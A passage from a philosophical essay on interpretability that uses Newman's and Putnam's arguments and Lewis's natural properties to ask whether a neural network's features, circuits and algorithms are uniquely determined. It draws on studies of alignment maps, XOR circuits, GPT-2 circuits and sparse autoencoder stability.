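The cube layer had only two admissible readings partly because its theory allowed just eight candidate vectors. Researchers who study real networks have no such list. If any vector can be a feature, some set of vectors satisfies *Sums* and *Economy* whatever the activations are. For any finite collection of pictures, the activations themselves satisfy *Sums*, and at least one of the sets that satisfy it has the fewest members. The theory's Ramsey sentence is then true of every layer, so we learn nothing about the cube layer from its being true there.

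Removing the list also changes what is true of the layer. "There are four features" was true on both the object reading and the property reading, but now three vectors are enough to produce all four activations: (−1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first is the activation for a blue egg. Adding the second gives a red egg, adding the third gives a blue cube, and adding both gives a red cube.

### Newman's objection

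Max Newman described the general problem in 1928. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we can know the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, but not what those parts are like in themselves. The same objection applies to Ramsey sentences. Suppose a doctor has a theory about an outbreak of fever, with two axioms:

- Everyone with a fever carries G, and nobody else does.
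- Every carrier caught G from an animal, and no two carriers caught it from the same animal.

"Carries G" and "caught G from" are theoretical terms, and the other words are familiar. Newman's argument then goes like this:

1. The Ramsey sentence says only that some property and some relation satisfy the axioms.
2. Any set of things counts as a property, and any list of pairs counts as a relation.
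3. The set of people with a fever satisfies the first axiom. If there are at least as many animals as people with a fever, one can pair each of these people with a different animal, and the list of pairs satisfies the second axiom.
4. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever there are enough animals, even if no germ exists.

The same reasoning applies to other theories. If a structure satisfies the axioms, fits the observable facts and has as many members as the world has things, its members can be paired one-to-one with those things. Observable members are paired with the observable things they describe, and the rest can be paired with the remaining things in any order. Each theoretical term can then apply to the things paired with its extension in the structure, which makes all the axioms true. The Ramsey sentence therefore means little more than that the theory fits the observable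 facts and that there are enough things.

One could resist the argument by moving words into the base vocabulary, as Papineau recommends for causal words. If "caught from" already has its ordinary meaning, an arbitrary list of pairs isn't enough, because each person must really have caught something from the animal. Otherwise, the second premise is the natural one to reject.

### Putnam's permutation argument

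In Newman's objection, the familiar words keep their usual meanings. But Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that one can reinterpret every word at once without changing which sentences are true.

Suppose a street has a bakery, a church and a pub, in that order. "The church is next to the bakery" is true, and "The pub is next to the bakery" is false. We can reinterpret these sentences so that "church" names the pub, "pub" names the church, and "next to" applies to two buildings exactly when they would be next to each other if the church and the pub swapped places. On this reading, "The church is next to the bakery" is about the pub, but it is still true, because the change to "next to" cancels the change to "church". "The pub is next to the bakery" is still false for the same reason.

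The same kind of reinterpretation works for any reshuffling of any collection of things. Putnam also showed how to reinterpret words so that each sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. He concluded that the truth of whole sentences can't determine what the words in them refer to.

One could reshuffle the vectors of the cube layer in this way only by also changing what "sum" and "activation" mean, which no admissible reading does. Putnam would ask what gives the base words their meanings. That is a fair question, but it applies to "weight" and "rabbit" as much as to "feature". Newman's objection is more troubling for interpretability because it leaves the theoretical words with almost no constraints even if the base words have definite meanings.

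### Natural properties

Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) by denying that all sets are equally good candidates for what a word refers to. Electrons resemble one another, whereas the members of a set containing a pub, two electrons and the number seven have nothing in common. He held that a word refers to the candidate that best combines two features: it makes most of what people say true, and it is a *natural* property, one that marks a real similarity between things. The reshuffled meaning of "next to" makes as much of what people say true as the ordinary meaning does, but it is much less natural.

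Gerhard Schurz (2005) likewise answered this kind of objection by restricting theoretical terms to natural properties. With this restriction, the doctor's Ramsey sentence means that people with a fever share some natural property that other people lack, which could well be false if their fevers have many different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the realist view behind such replies, on which natural kinds exist independently of our theories, so speakers don't choose which properties are natural.

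Putnam had already answered replies of this sort when discussing causal theories of reference. He said that the restriction is *just more theory*. Someone who says "words refer to natural properties" has added another sentence to what they believe, and one can reinterpret "natural" and "refer" along with all the other words so that this sentence is also true on the reshuffled reading.

Lewis thought that this missed the point. His restriction requires the candidates themselves to be natural, which is different from requiring a sentence about naturalness to be true on some reading. If a park bans dogs, a man doesn't comply by calling his dog a cat. Lewis's reply seems good, but it only helps if some properties really are more natural than others, and we would still need to know which ones those are inside a neural network.

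### Translating a network into any algorithm

Interpretability has a version of Newman's problem, with algorithms in place of theories. Suppose a network receives four items and should answer yes if the first two match each other and the last two match each other, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, stores the two results as variables and compares them. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers need an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the network's activations into a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to each variable.

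They can then run an *interchange intervention*. They give the network an input in which both pairs match and translate its activation. They replace the numbers for the first variable with those from an input in which the first pair doesn't match, translate the result back into an activation and let the network finish. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change from yes to no. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

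Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no restriction on the map, then for any algorithm that solves the network's task, some map makes the network pass every such test. They assume that:

- one could list the possible inputs one after another, as one could list all texts, even if the list never ends;
- different inputs lead to different activations at every layer;
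- at every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for some activation;
- the network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answer for every input.

The second assumption could fail if layers discarded information. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. They also tested a small trained network on 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activation.

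The map gives each activation a different code and writes that code into every position of the new list. Since each code belongs to only one activation, the value of any of the algorithm's variables can be looked up from it. An intervention then combines codes from different inputs, which usually gives a list that no single input would produce. The map is built to turn each of these lists back into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations for this, because when an activation makes one answer score higher than all the others, a small enough change to the activation leaves the answer the same.

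The network passes the tests because whoever builds the map has already worked out what the algorithm would do. As in Newman's argument, the remaining requirements mostly concern behaviour and numbers. The network has to solve the task and have enough distinct activations and neurons. Papineau's advice to include causal words doesn't solve the problem here. The tests do change the network, but the choice of map determines which change counts as a change to a given variable.

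*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) relates the theorem to earlier arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement many different computations. Many philosophers thought that requiring the right causal relations between an object's parts would block these arguments. The theorem suggests that this requirement does little to block them if one can redescribe the parts freely.

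In a smaller example, Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits for the same task. The first checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. The second checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four items, so it has no component for the last pair. But whether the last pair matches follows from the first pair's result and the final answer, so a translation turns the second circuit into the first. Setting the first-pair variable without disturbing the last-pair variable requires fixing one component of the second circuit and also changing what another component computes.

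Many people would say the second circuit doesn't really use the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that it does in a minimal sense, because we can use the translation to control the second circuit as the algorithm requires, but they think some true claims of this kind don't explain much. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, so the dispute is about which translations to permit.

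### What happens with trained maps

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and measured their accuracy on tests held out from training. The simplest maps assigned neurons directly to variables. Linear maps could also rotate the space of activations, and non-linear maps were reversible neural networks.

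On the matching task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two results separate there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even for some networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

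The results for language models were more striking. The task was to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the correct name, in this case "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the name that is repeated and then picks the other one. Of the four sizes of Pythia model tested, only the larger two learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task. Since the untrained models couldn't, the maps must have supplied something they lacked.

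Some maps were hard to learn. For an algorithm that stores only a copy of the first item in the matching task, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it did not get above 55% even on the training data. They suspect the map was too small to fit such a complicated function. Geiger and colleagues remark that multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps. Their remark matches the result for the copying algorithm but not most of the other results.

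In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to say whether the middle of three pairs matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. They trained some networks to use one algorithm and others to use a rival. The first algorithm checks the middle pair together with the first, then the middle pair together with the last, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The rival checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers yes if the middle pair matches too.

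With linear maps, the intended algorithm scored almost perfectly at the layer where training had put it. The wrong one scored about 75% in networks built for the first algorithm and about 65% in those built for the rival. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is good evidence that non-linear maps can hide a real difference between networks, but weaker evidence that linear maps find the right algorithm in general, because training had put the variables into particular neurons, where simple maps could find them.

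### How much linearity excludes

The experiments suggest allowing only linear maps, but how much this excludes depends on how many inputs one considers. The cube layer has four activations, (±1, ±1), one for each kind of picture. A yes-or-no property can be true or false of each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such properties. A lookup table can read all 16 from the activations. A linear threshold, which outputs yes when a weighted sum of the two numbers exceeds some value, can read 14.

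These 14 include red, cube and "anything but a blue egg", which is true when the two numbers add up to more than −1. The two exceptions are "red cube or blue egg" and its opposite, "red egg or blue cube". To read the first of these, one would need weights *u* and *v* and a constant *b* for which

*u* + *v* + *b* > 0 and −*u* − *v* + *b* > 0

for the red cube and the blue egg, and

*u* − *v* + *b* < 0 and −*u* + *v* + *b* < 0

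for the other two. Adding the first two inequalities gives *b* > 0, while adding the last two gives *b* < 0, so no such numbers exist. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out the opposite property.

Thomas Cover published a general count in 1965. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, the number of yes-or-no properties that a linear threshold can read is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)]

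where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on one line. For the cube layer, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

If *N* is at most *d* + 1, the count is 2ᴺ, so requiring linearity rules out no labelling. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, one could label 1,001 inputs yes or no by tossing a coin, and some linear threshold would normally reproduce the labels. With 2,002 inputs, half of all labellings can be reproduced this way, and with 3,000, fewer than one in a billion can.

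A researcher who finds a linear threshold for some property in a few hundred examples has therefore learned little from the fit alone. The threshold also has to classify new examples correctly, and one fitted to coin tosses would do so only about half the time. An alignment map has to pass intervention tests as well, so this count doesn't measure how many algorithms a linear map allows. But it shows that linearity isn't enough to make a property natural.

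### Natural properties or more axioms?

Restrictions such as linearity, sparsity and success in causal tests could limit the acceptable readings, as Lewis's natural properties are meant to. Or they could be "just more theory", open to the same reinterpretation as the rest. For example, a non-linear translation can produce a new list in which each variable is a single entry, so anyone can read the variable linearly from that list. If "linear" could mean "linear after some translation", the restriction would exclude nothing.

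This move fails if linearity concerns the activations that the network actually computes. "Activation" and "weighted sum" belong to the base vocabulary, and one can check whether a given map is linear without first deciding what the features are. Lewis's reply to Putnam works here, since a non-linear map doesn't become linear just because someone finds a way to describe it as linear.

It is harder to show that linear properties are the natural ones for a network. There is some reason to think they are, because a neuron typically starts by computing a weighted sum of earlier activations and so can respond to a linear property in one step. But several layers together can use information in other forms. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although they know of no non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large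 language model. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps somewhat intuitive, since the accuracy of these maps in one Pythia model roughly tracked the model's own performance during training, but they admit that they can't formally justify this intuition. For now, linearity looks more like an axiom that may hold for many networks than a definition of what is natural in them.

Sparsity is a weaker candidate. If a dictionary can be any size, each input's activation can have its own entry, so that every activation uses exactly one entry. This is the object reading of the cube layer on a larger scale. A penalty on dictionary size would exclude this reading for large collections of inputs, but someone has to choose the penalty. Causal tests exclude many readings once the permitted maps are limited, but they can't supply the limit by themselves, because the theorem guarantees that some unrestricted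 map will get a perfect score.

The closest thing to naturalness in this work is probably generalisation, because what we learn from some things that share a natural property is often a good guide to the others. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps on one set of names and testing them on another. The non-linear map for an untrained Pythia model failed, although it had scored perfectly when the names overlapped. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The untrained model's map had apparently depended on particular names, while the trained model contained something that carried over to new ones.

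Geiger and colleagues also use generalisation to distinguish an algorithm that explains from one that merely fits. They report that in work by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. If a map were made only to fit the original questions, there would be no reason to expect it to work on the new ones. If it failed, the researchers couldn't reinterpret it to fit the results, because they fixed it before the test.

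But whether a reading generalises depends on which new cases one tries. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restriction on maps may vary with the system, the task and what people want to explain, whereas Lewis's natural properties don't depend on anyone's aims. More than one reading may also pass on new cases. Both readings of the cube layer, for example, could pass if later neurons used both sets of vectors. The restrictions would then rule out the absurd readings but leave two sensible ones.

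## How many readings "circuit" allows

In a small enough network, one can list and count every acceptable reading. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Explaining it means identifying which part of the network computes XOR and what steps that part carries out.

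Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for its steps in the network. Méloux and colleagues took their criteria from both groups, and each criterion can serve as an axiom.

- *Same output.* Run on its own, the circuit gives the same answer as the whole network on every test input. Its *circuit error* is then zero.
- *Consistency.* Each neuron in the circuit acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it. Some cut-off separates the activations for which the gate should output 1 from those for which it should output 0.
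- *Interchange.* The network's interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm is 100%, so it passes every test in which researchers swap activations between inputs.

### Counting the readings

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork of the XOR network on its own, and 85 of them satisfied *Same output*. Under *Consistency*, these circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then tried to place the steps of two XOR algorithms in the network's neurons. After discarding redundant placements, they found 159 that satisfied *Interchange*, including some for each algorithm.

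The count of circuits is on the high side because *Same output* doesn't require a circuit to be minimal. Adding an idle connection to a circuit yields a second circuit, and the whole network also counts as one. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits still did not narrow the candidates to one explanation. The count of interpretations is, if anything, too low, because the search ignored gates spread over several neurons.

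As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer readings, probably because they had less spare capacity. The number of readings fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, but not significantly beyond that. This is some reason to expect fewer readings in a language model, which performs many tasks, but no reason to expect only one.

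Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 circuits in its last layers alone, which had only three neurons each. Joining any of these circuits to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, though a large one. The researchers accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

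### What the axioms settle

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The circuit uses two neurons from the first hidden layer. Each neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both inputs are 1.

A gate outputs only 0 or 1, so someone has to choose a cut-off. With a high cut-off, P is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when neither input is 1. With a low cut-off, it is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The same is true of Q. XOR requires one gate of each kind, because exactly one input is 1 when NAND outputs 1 and NOR outputs 0. If P is the NAND gate, Q must be the NOR gate, and vice versa. The table applies the supervaluation rule to the 24 interpretations.

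| Sentence | Interpretations on which it is true | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P is a NAND gate. | 12 | indeterminate |
| P or Q is a NAND gate. | 24 | true |
| P and Q are the same kind of gate. | 0 | false |
| R, a neuron in the next layer, is a NOR gate. | 4 | indeterminate |

The rule treats 12 out of 24 and 4 out of 24 alike. This seems right, because the counts aren't probabilities. They depend partly on how many gates the rest of the circuit could contain, which has nothing to do with P or R.

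*Interchange* gives a different result for the same network. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them fitted, in a total of twelve placements. In all twelve, Q separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the other cases, as a NAND gate does. Under *Consistency*, Q did this in only half of the interpretations. The results differ because *Consistency* tests only whether labels fit the activations, while *Interchange* also depends on how later neurons respond when someone changes an activation. P's role still varies under *Interchange*. P usually separates the case where neither input is 1 from the others, but in two placements only the layer's third neuron does this.

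The number of circuits raises a different issue from the number of gates. This network has 59 subnetworks that satisfy *Same output*, and the word "circuit" could simply apply to all of them. "This subnetwork is a circuit for XOR" would then be true or false in every case. The problem arises when researchers talk about "the circuit", as Méloux and colleagues show that many do. If some of the 59 contain a certain neuron and others don't, "the circuit contains this neuron" is indeterminate on Carnap's view, and on Lewis's view "the circuit" refers to nothing. Researchers can avoid this by writing "a circuit", but rewording doesn't help with P, because a neuron with one cut-off can't be both a NAND gate and a NOR gate.

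### Restatements and rivals

Some of the twelve placements are the same explanation in different words. For example, one of the four formulas amounts to "at least one, and not both", and another to "not (both or neither)", which is equivalent. To count readings properly, we need a rule for when two readings are the same.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that any network that fits one also fits the other. The two formulas pass this test. If a neuron outputs 1 for "at least one", the same neuron with 0 and 1 swapped outputs 1 for "neither", so every network that implements one formula implements the other. The remaining two formulas form a similar pair, which reduces the twelve placements to six.

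A real alternative would be to compute XOR as "A without B, or B without A". A network could do this with one neuron for each half. Both neurons would be off when neither input is 1 and when both are, so the layer's activations would be the same in these two cases. The layer therefore can't contain a step for "at least one", which is false in the first case and true in the second. This network implements this algorithm and not the one that uses "at least one", so the algorithms are different even though both compute XOR.

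These verdicts depend on which alignment maps one permits. If 1 must always stand for the higher activation, a network with a neuron for "at least one" need not have a neuron for "neither", and even the two restatements no longer count as equivalent. If one permits every map, almost all distinctions disappear, as they did for unrestricted maps in the previous section. Sun and Toneva also prove that one has to fix the level of detail in advance. Otherwise, one could describe each network as a single step from input to output, and any two networks with the same behaviour would share an interpretation.

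The criterion also doesn't determine where an algorithm is in the network. Sun and Toneva define a network as implementing an algorithm if at least one permitted map fits, so placing a step in P and placing it in the third neuron count as the same interpretation. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible explanations because their causal paths differ. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a researcher who wants to edit the network needs to know where the step is.

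Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing the activations of many networks, without writing the algorithms down. To check the method, they built 600 networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each network used one of six known algorithms, four of which sort the list first. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one non-sorting algorithm averaged 0.01. Equivalence may therefore be a matter of degree. If the four sorting algorithms were the admissible readings of some network, it would be true that the network sorts the list, but indeterminate how it checks the sorted list.

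### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can look for several that do the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 for the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They looked for sets of connections that perform the task when every other connection contributes zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

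Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and 11 were in every circuit. The penalty was not the main cause of the low overlap, because 20 searches without it produced circuits with only 20 of 6,560 connections in common.

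Chen and colleagues explain this by the way contributions add up. Suppose four connections add 3, 2, 4 and 1 to the score of the right name. The first two add a total of 5, and so do the last two. With tens of thousands of connections, many combinations have nearly the same total, and small differences don't matter if the right name is well ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap exist under certain assumptions, including that the model behaves roughly linearly near the inputs being studied.

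The 4.1% figure probably makes the two circuits look more independent than they are. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the names, even though about 93% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. Either the other circuit depends heavily on the 96 shared connections, or the thousands of leftover connections interfere with it.

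Other results in the same paper suggest that a few shared connections do matter a lot. Among the 11 that all 20 circuits had in common, Chen and colleagues found three that by themselves favored the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that did the task well.

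So "the circuit contains at least one of these three connections" may be determinately true, much like "P or Q is a NAND gate". But this depends on what counts as one task. When Chen and colleagues separated the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group that contained none of the three connections. "Task" belongs to the base vocabulary, and choosing different sentences changes which claims about circuits are true.

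The three connections also point to a risk in Sun and Toneva's method. In their experiment on this task, they made variants of GPT-2 by ablating attention heads outside a published circuit, and assumed that the variants kept the original interpretation. They say the method only requires finding components that are individually unimportant. Each of the three connections would count as unimportant by that test, but a variant without two of them could no longer do the task.

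*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is a single-author preprint on a narrower question about groups of neurons. It uses at most 11 test questions for each of its three main models, small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. One question is who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but finding it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

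A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer without the other.

Such alternatives were rarer when the model was more confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the difference between the scores of the right answer and the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where this difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. One would expect this, since a less confident model needs less of a push. But Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and describes the result as exploratory.

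In the other nine confident cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared a neuron, but they may not all have shared the same one. For example, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*} overlap in pairs, but no neuron is in all three. "Neuron *a* is one of the neurons responsible" could therefore be indeterminate even for a confident model.

The experiment has other limits. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers and didn't check what text the model would produce. The search also covered only 12 neurons chosen in advance, at the last position of the prompt. A set of neurons that can change an answer may not be the set that normally produces it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about circuits than the GPT-2 results.

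### Full access to the weights

The XOR network has only four basic inputs, and Méloux and colleagues could check every part of it. If several readings satisfy the axioms even when researchers know every weight and activation, there seems to be nothing left to discover that would settle which reading is correct, so the answer would be indeterminate rather than unknown.

For a network this small, the argument is strong, but it assumes that the axioms capture everything researchers mean. Someone who knew only about *Consistency* might have concluded that no fact about the network bears on whether Q is a NAND gate, but interchange interventions do. To conclude that a question has no answer, one needs to know all the facts about the network and that researchers have no further criterion in mind. The second is harder to know because researchers haven't agreed on their criteria.

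The argument also assumes that all the relevant facts are in the finished network. One could instead hold that a circuit is whatever part training shaped to perform a task, much as many biologists say the heart is for pumping because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Two subnetworks that do equally well now might have different histories, and saved copies from earlier in training could show which one training had shaped. Méloux and colleagues found several readings even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, but on this view those networks have no circuits.

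Researchers can have a large model's weights and still be far from knowing everything that follows from them. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections at the level Chen and colleagues studied, which gives about 2^32,500 possible subgraphs. Méloux and colleagues cite work on how hard it is for any computer to search such subgraphs, and suggest that explanations of networks may therefore remain underdetermined.

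Researchers can still sometimes show that a sentence is indeterminate without a complete search, because they need only two acceptable readings that give it different truth values. To show that it is determinately true, they must rule out every acceptable reading that makes it false. If the 20 circuits for GPT-2 are all acceptable, "the circuit contains this connection" is indeterminate for 7,371 connections. All 20 circuits share another 11 connections, but a further search might find an acceptable circuit that leaves one of them out, so the sentence has not been shown to be determinately true for those 11.

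### Must an explanation be unique?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which none of this matters as long as an explanation helps people predict or control what a network does. Their example is a dispute about interventions. Makelov and colleagues had objected that an intervention can give a false picture of the mechanism by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control.

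Yavuz's results show how patching can control a model's answer even when more than one group works. The patched groups had similar effects when the question was reworded, but much weaker effects on other questions. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer to one question can use any group that does so.

The pragmatic reply is less convincing when the aim is to ensure that a model can't do something. A researcher who removed one of the three important connections in GPT-2 would find that the model still did the task almost perfectly. Ruling out a behaviour requires claims that hold for every acceptable circuit, so the number of circuits matters in practice too.

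Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that served the same purpose and left out the same details, and these still disagreed about which steps a network carries out and where. Science often accepts several explanations of one thing, but philosophers who defend this pluralism usually have in mind explanations that differ in purpose or in the details they leave out, so their defense isn't enough here. Méloux and colleagues also note that people tend to prefer a single coherent explanation, but this preference isn't evidence that one exists.

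If uniqueness does matter, researchers need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and for why the parts it leaves out make no difference. They also favour testing each explanation in several independent ways.

Stricter tests can expose bad explanations. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

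It is less clear whether stricter tests lead to a single circuit. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of another search method on the GPT-2 task. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, they shared 35 of the 644 connections that any of them used. When they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, they shared 226 of 787. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter version keeps connections that preserve the model's output in general and aren't specific to the task. If so, the circuits agree more without better explaining how the model chooses the name.

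A criterion isn't correct just because it leaves only one circuit. Researchers could number all the possible circuits and always choose the first acceptable one, which would guarantee a unique answer but wouldn't show which circuit the model uses. A stricter criterion needs other support, such as better predictions about inputs and interventions that researchers haven't yet tried.

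## How many readings "feature" allows

If the nodes of a circuit are features, any doubt about which features a network has applies to its circuits too. Many researchers have hoped for a list of features that would leave no such doubt. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no entry breaks down into simpler ones). Experiments with SAEs test only indirectly whether a network has a canonical list, because an SAE may fail to find one that exists.

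### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The two Pythia dictionaries that shared 42% of their latents came from a small model. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model. These dictionaries differed only in their random starting numbers (the *seed*) and shared 30% of their latents.

To compare two dictionaries, they paired the latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

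A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. This is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But suppose three runs produce latents at 0, 40 and 80 degrees in some plane. The latent at 40 degrees matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, so it is unclear whether the runs found one feature or two.

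Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. If every run drew its latents from one list of modest size, this share should fall to zero as more runs are added. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their results better, though nine runs are a small basis for extrapolation.

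Much of the disagreement comes from TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest latent values for each activation and set the rest to zero. Standard SAEs, which penalise the size of the values instead, agreed more often. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size for GPT-2 and found a close counterpart for 94% of latents. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier high figures for GPT-2 came from smaller dictionaries and standard SAEs. In their own tests, overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

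### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called *stitching*, and measuring how well the changed dictionary rebuilt activations. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for another language model, Gemma 2 2B.

In GPT-2, adding a latent that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually reduced that dictionary's error. For example, the larger dictionary, with 1,536 latents, had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the smaller dictionary, with 768, had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the latents without a close counterpart reduced the smaller dictionary's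 error by almost 10%.

So the smaller dictionary had missed some information. A larger dictionary could still be complete. But larger dictionaries also contain many latents that closely resemble ones in the smaller dictionary, and adding these made the error worse because the stitched dictionary then represented the same information twice. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as if they were compounds of them.

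Sparsity can encourage such compounds, as in the cube layer, and a larger dictionary has more room for them. Leask and colleagues point out that, with three colours and three shapes, a larger dictionary can use nine latents for the combinations instead of six for the separate properties.

To look for compounds directly, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It represented 49,152 GPT-2 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

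This is good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. The rest might be what makes the Einstein latent about Einstein rather than another German scientist. The test also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the parts separately. And since the meta-latents come from an SAE too, they may not be atomic either, and another seed might have produced different ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list, but they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

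### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

When a latent from one training run doesn't reappear in another, the second run may have missed that part of the activation space or divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and changed only the initial weights. They called a latent *stable* if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and *unstable* if at most 5% did. About half the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable.

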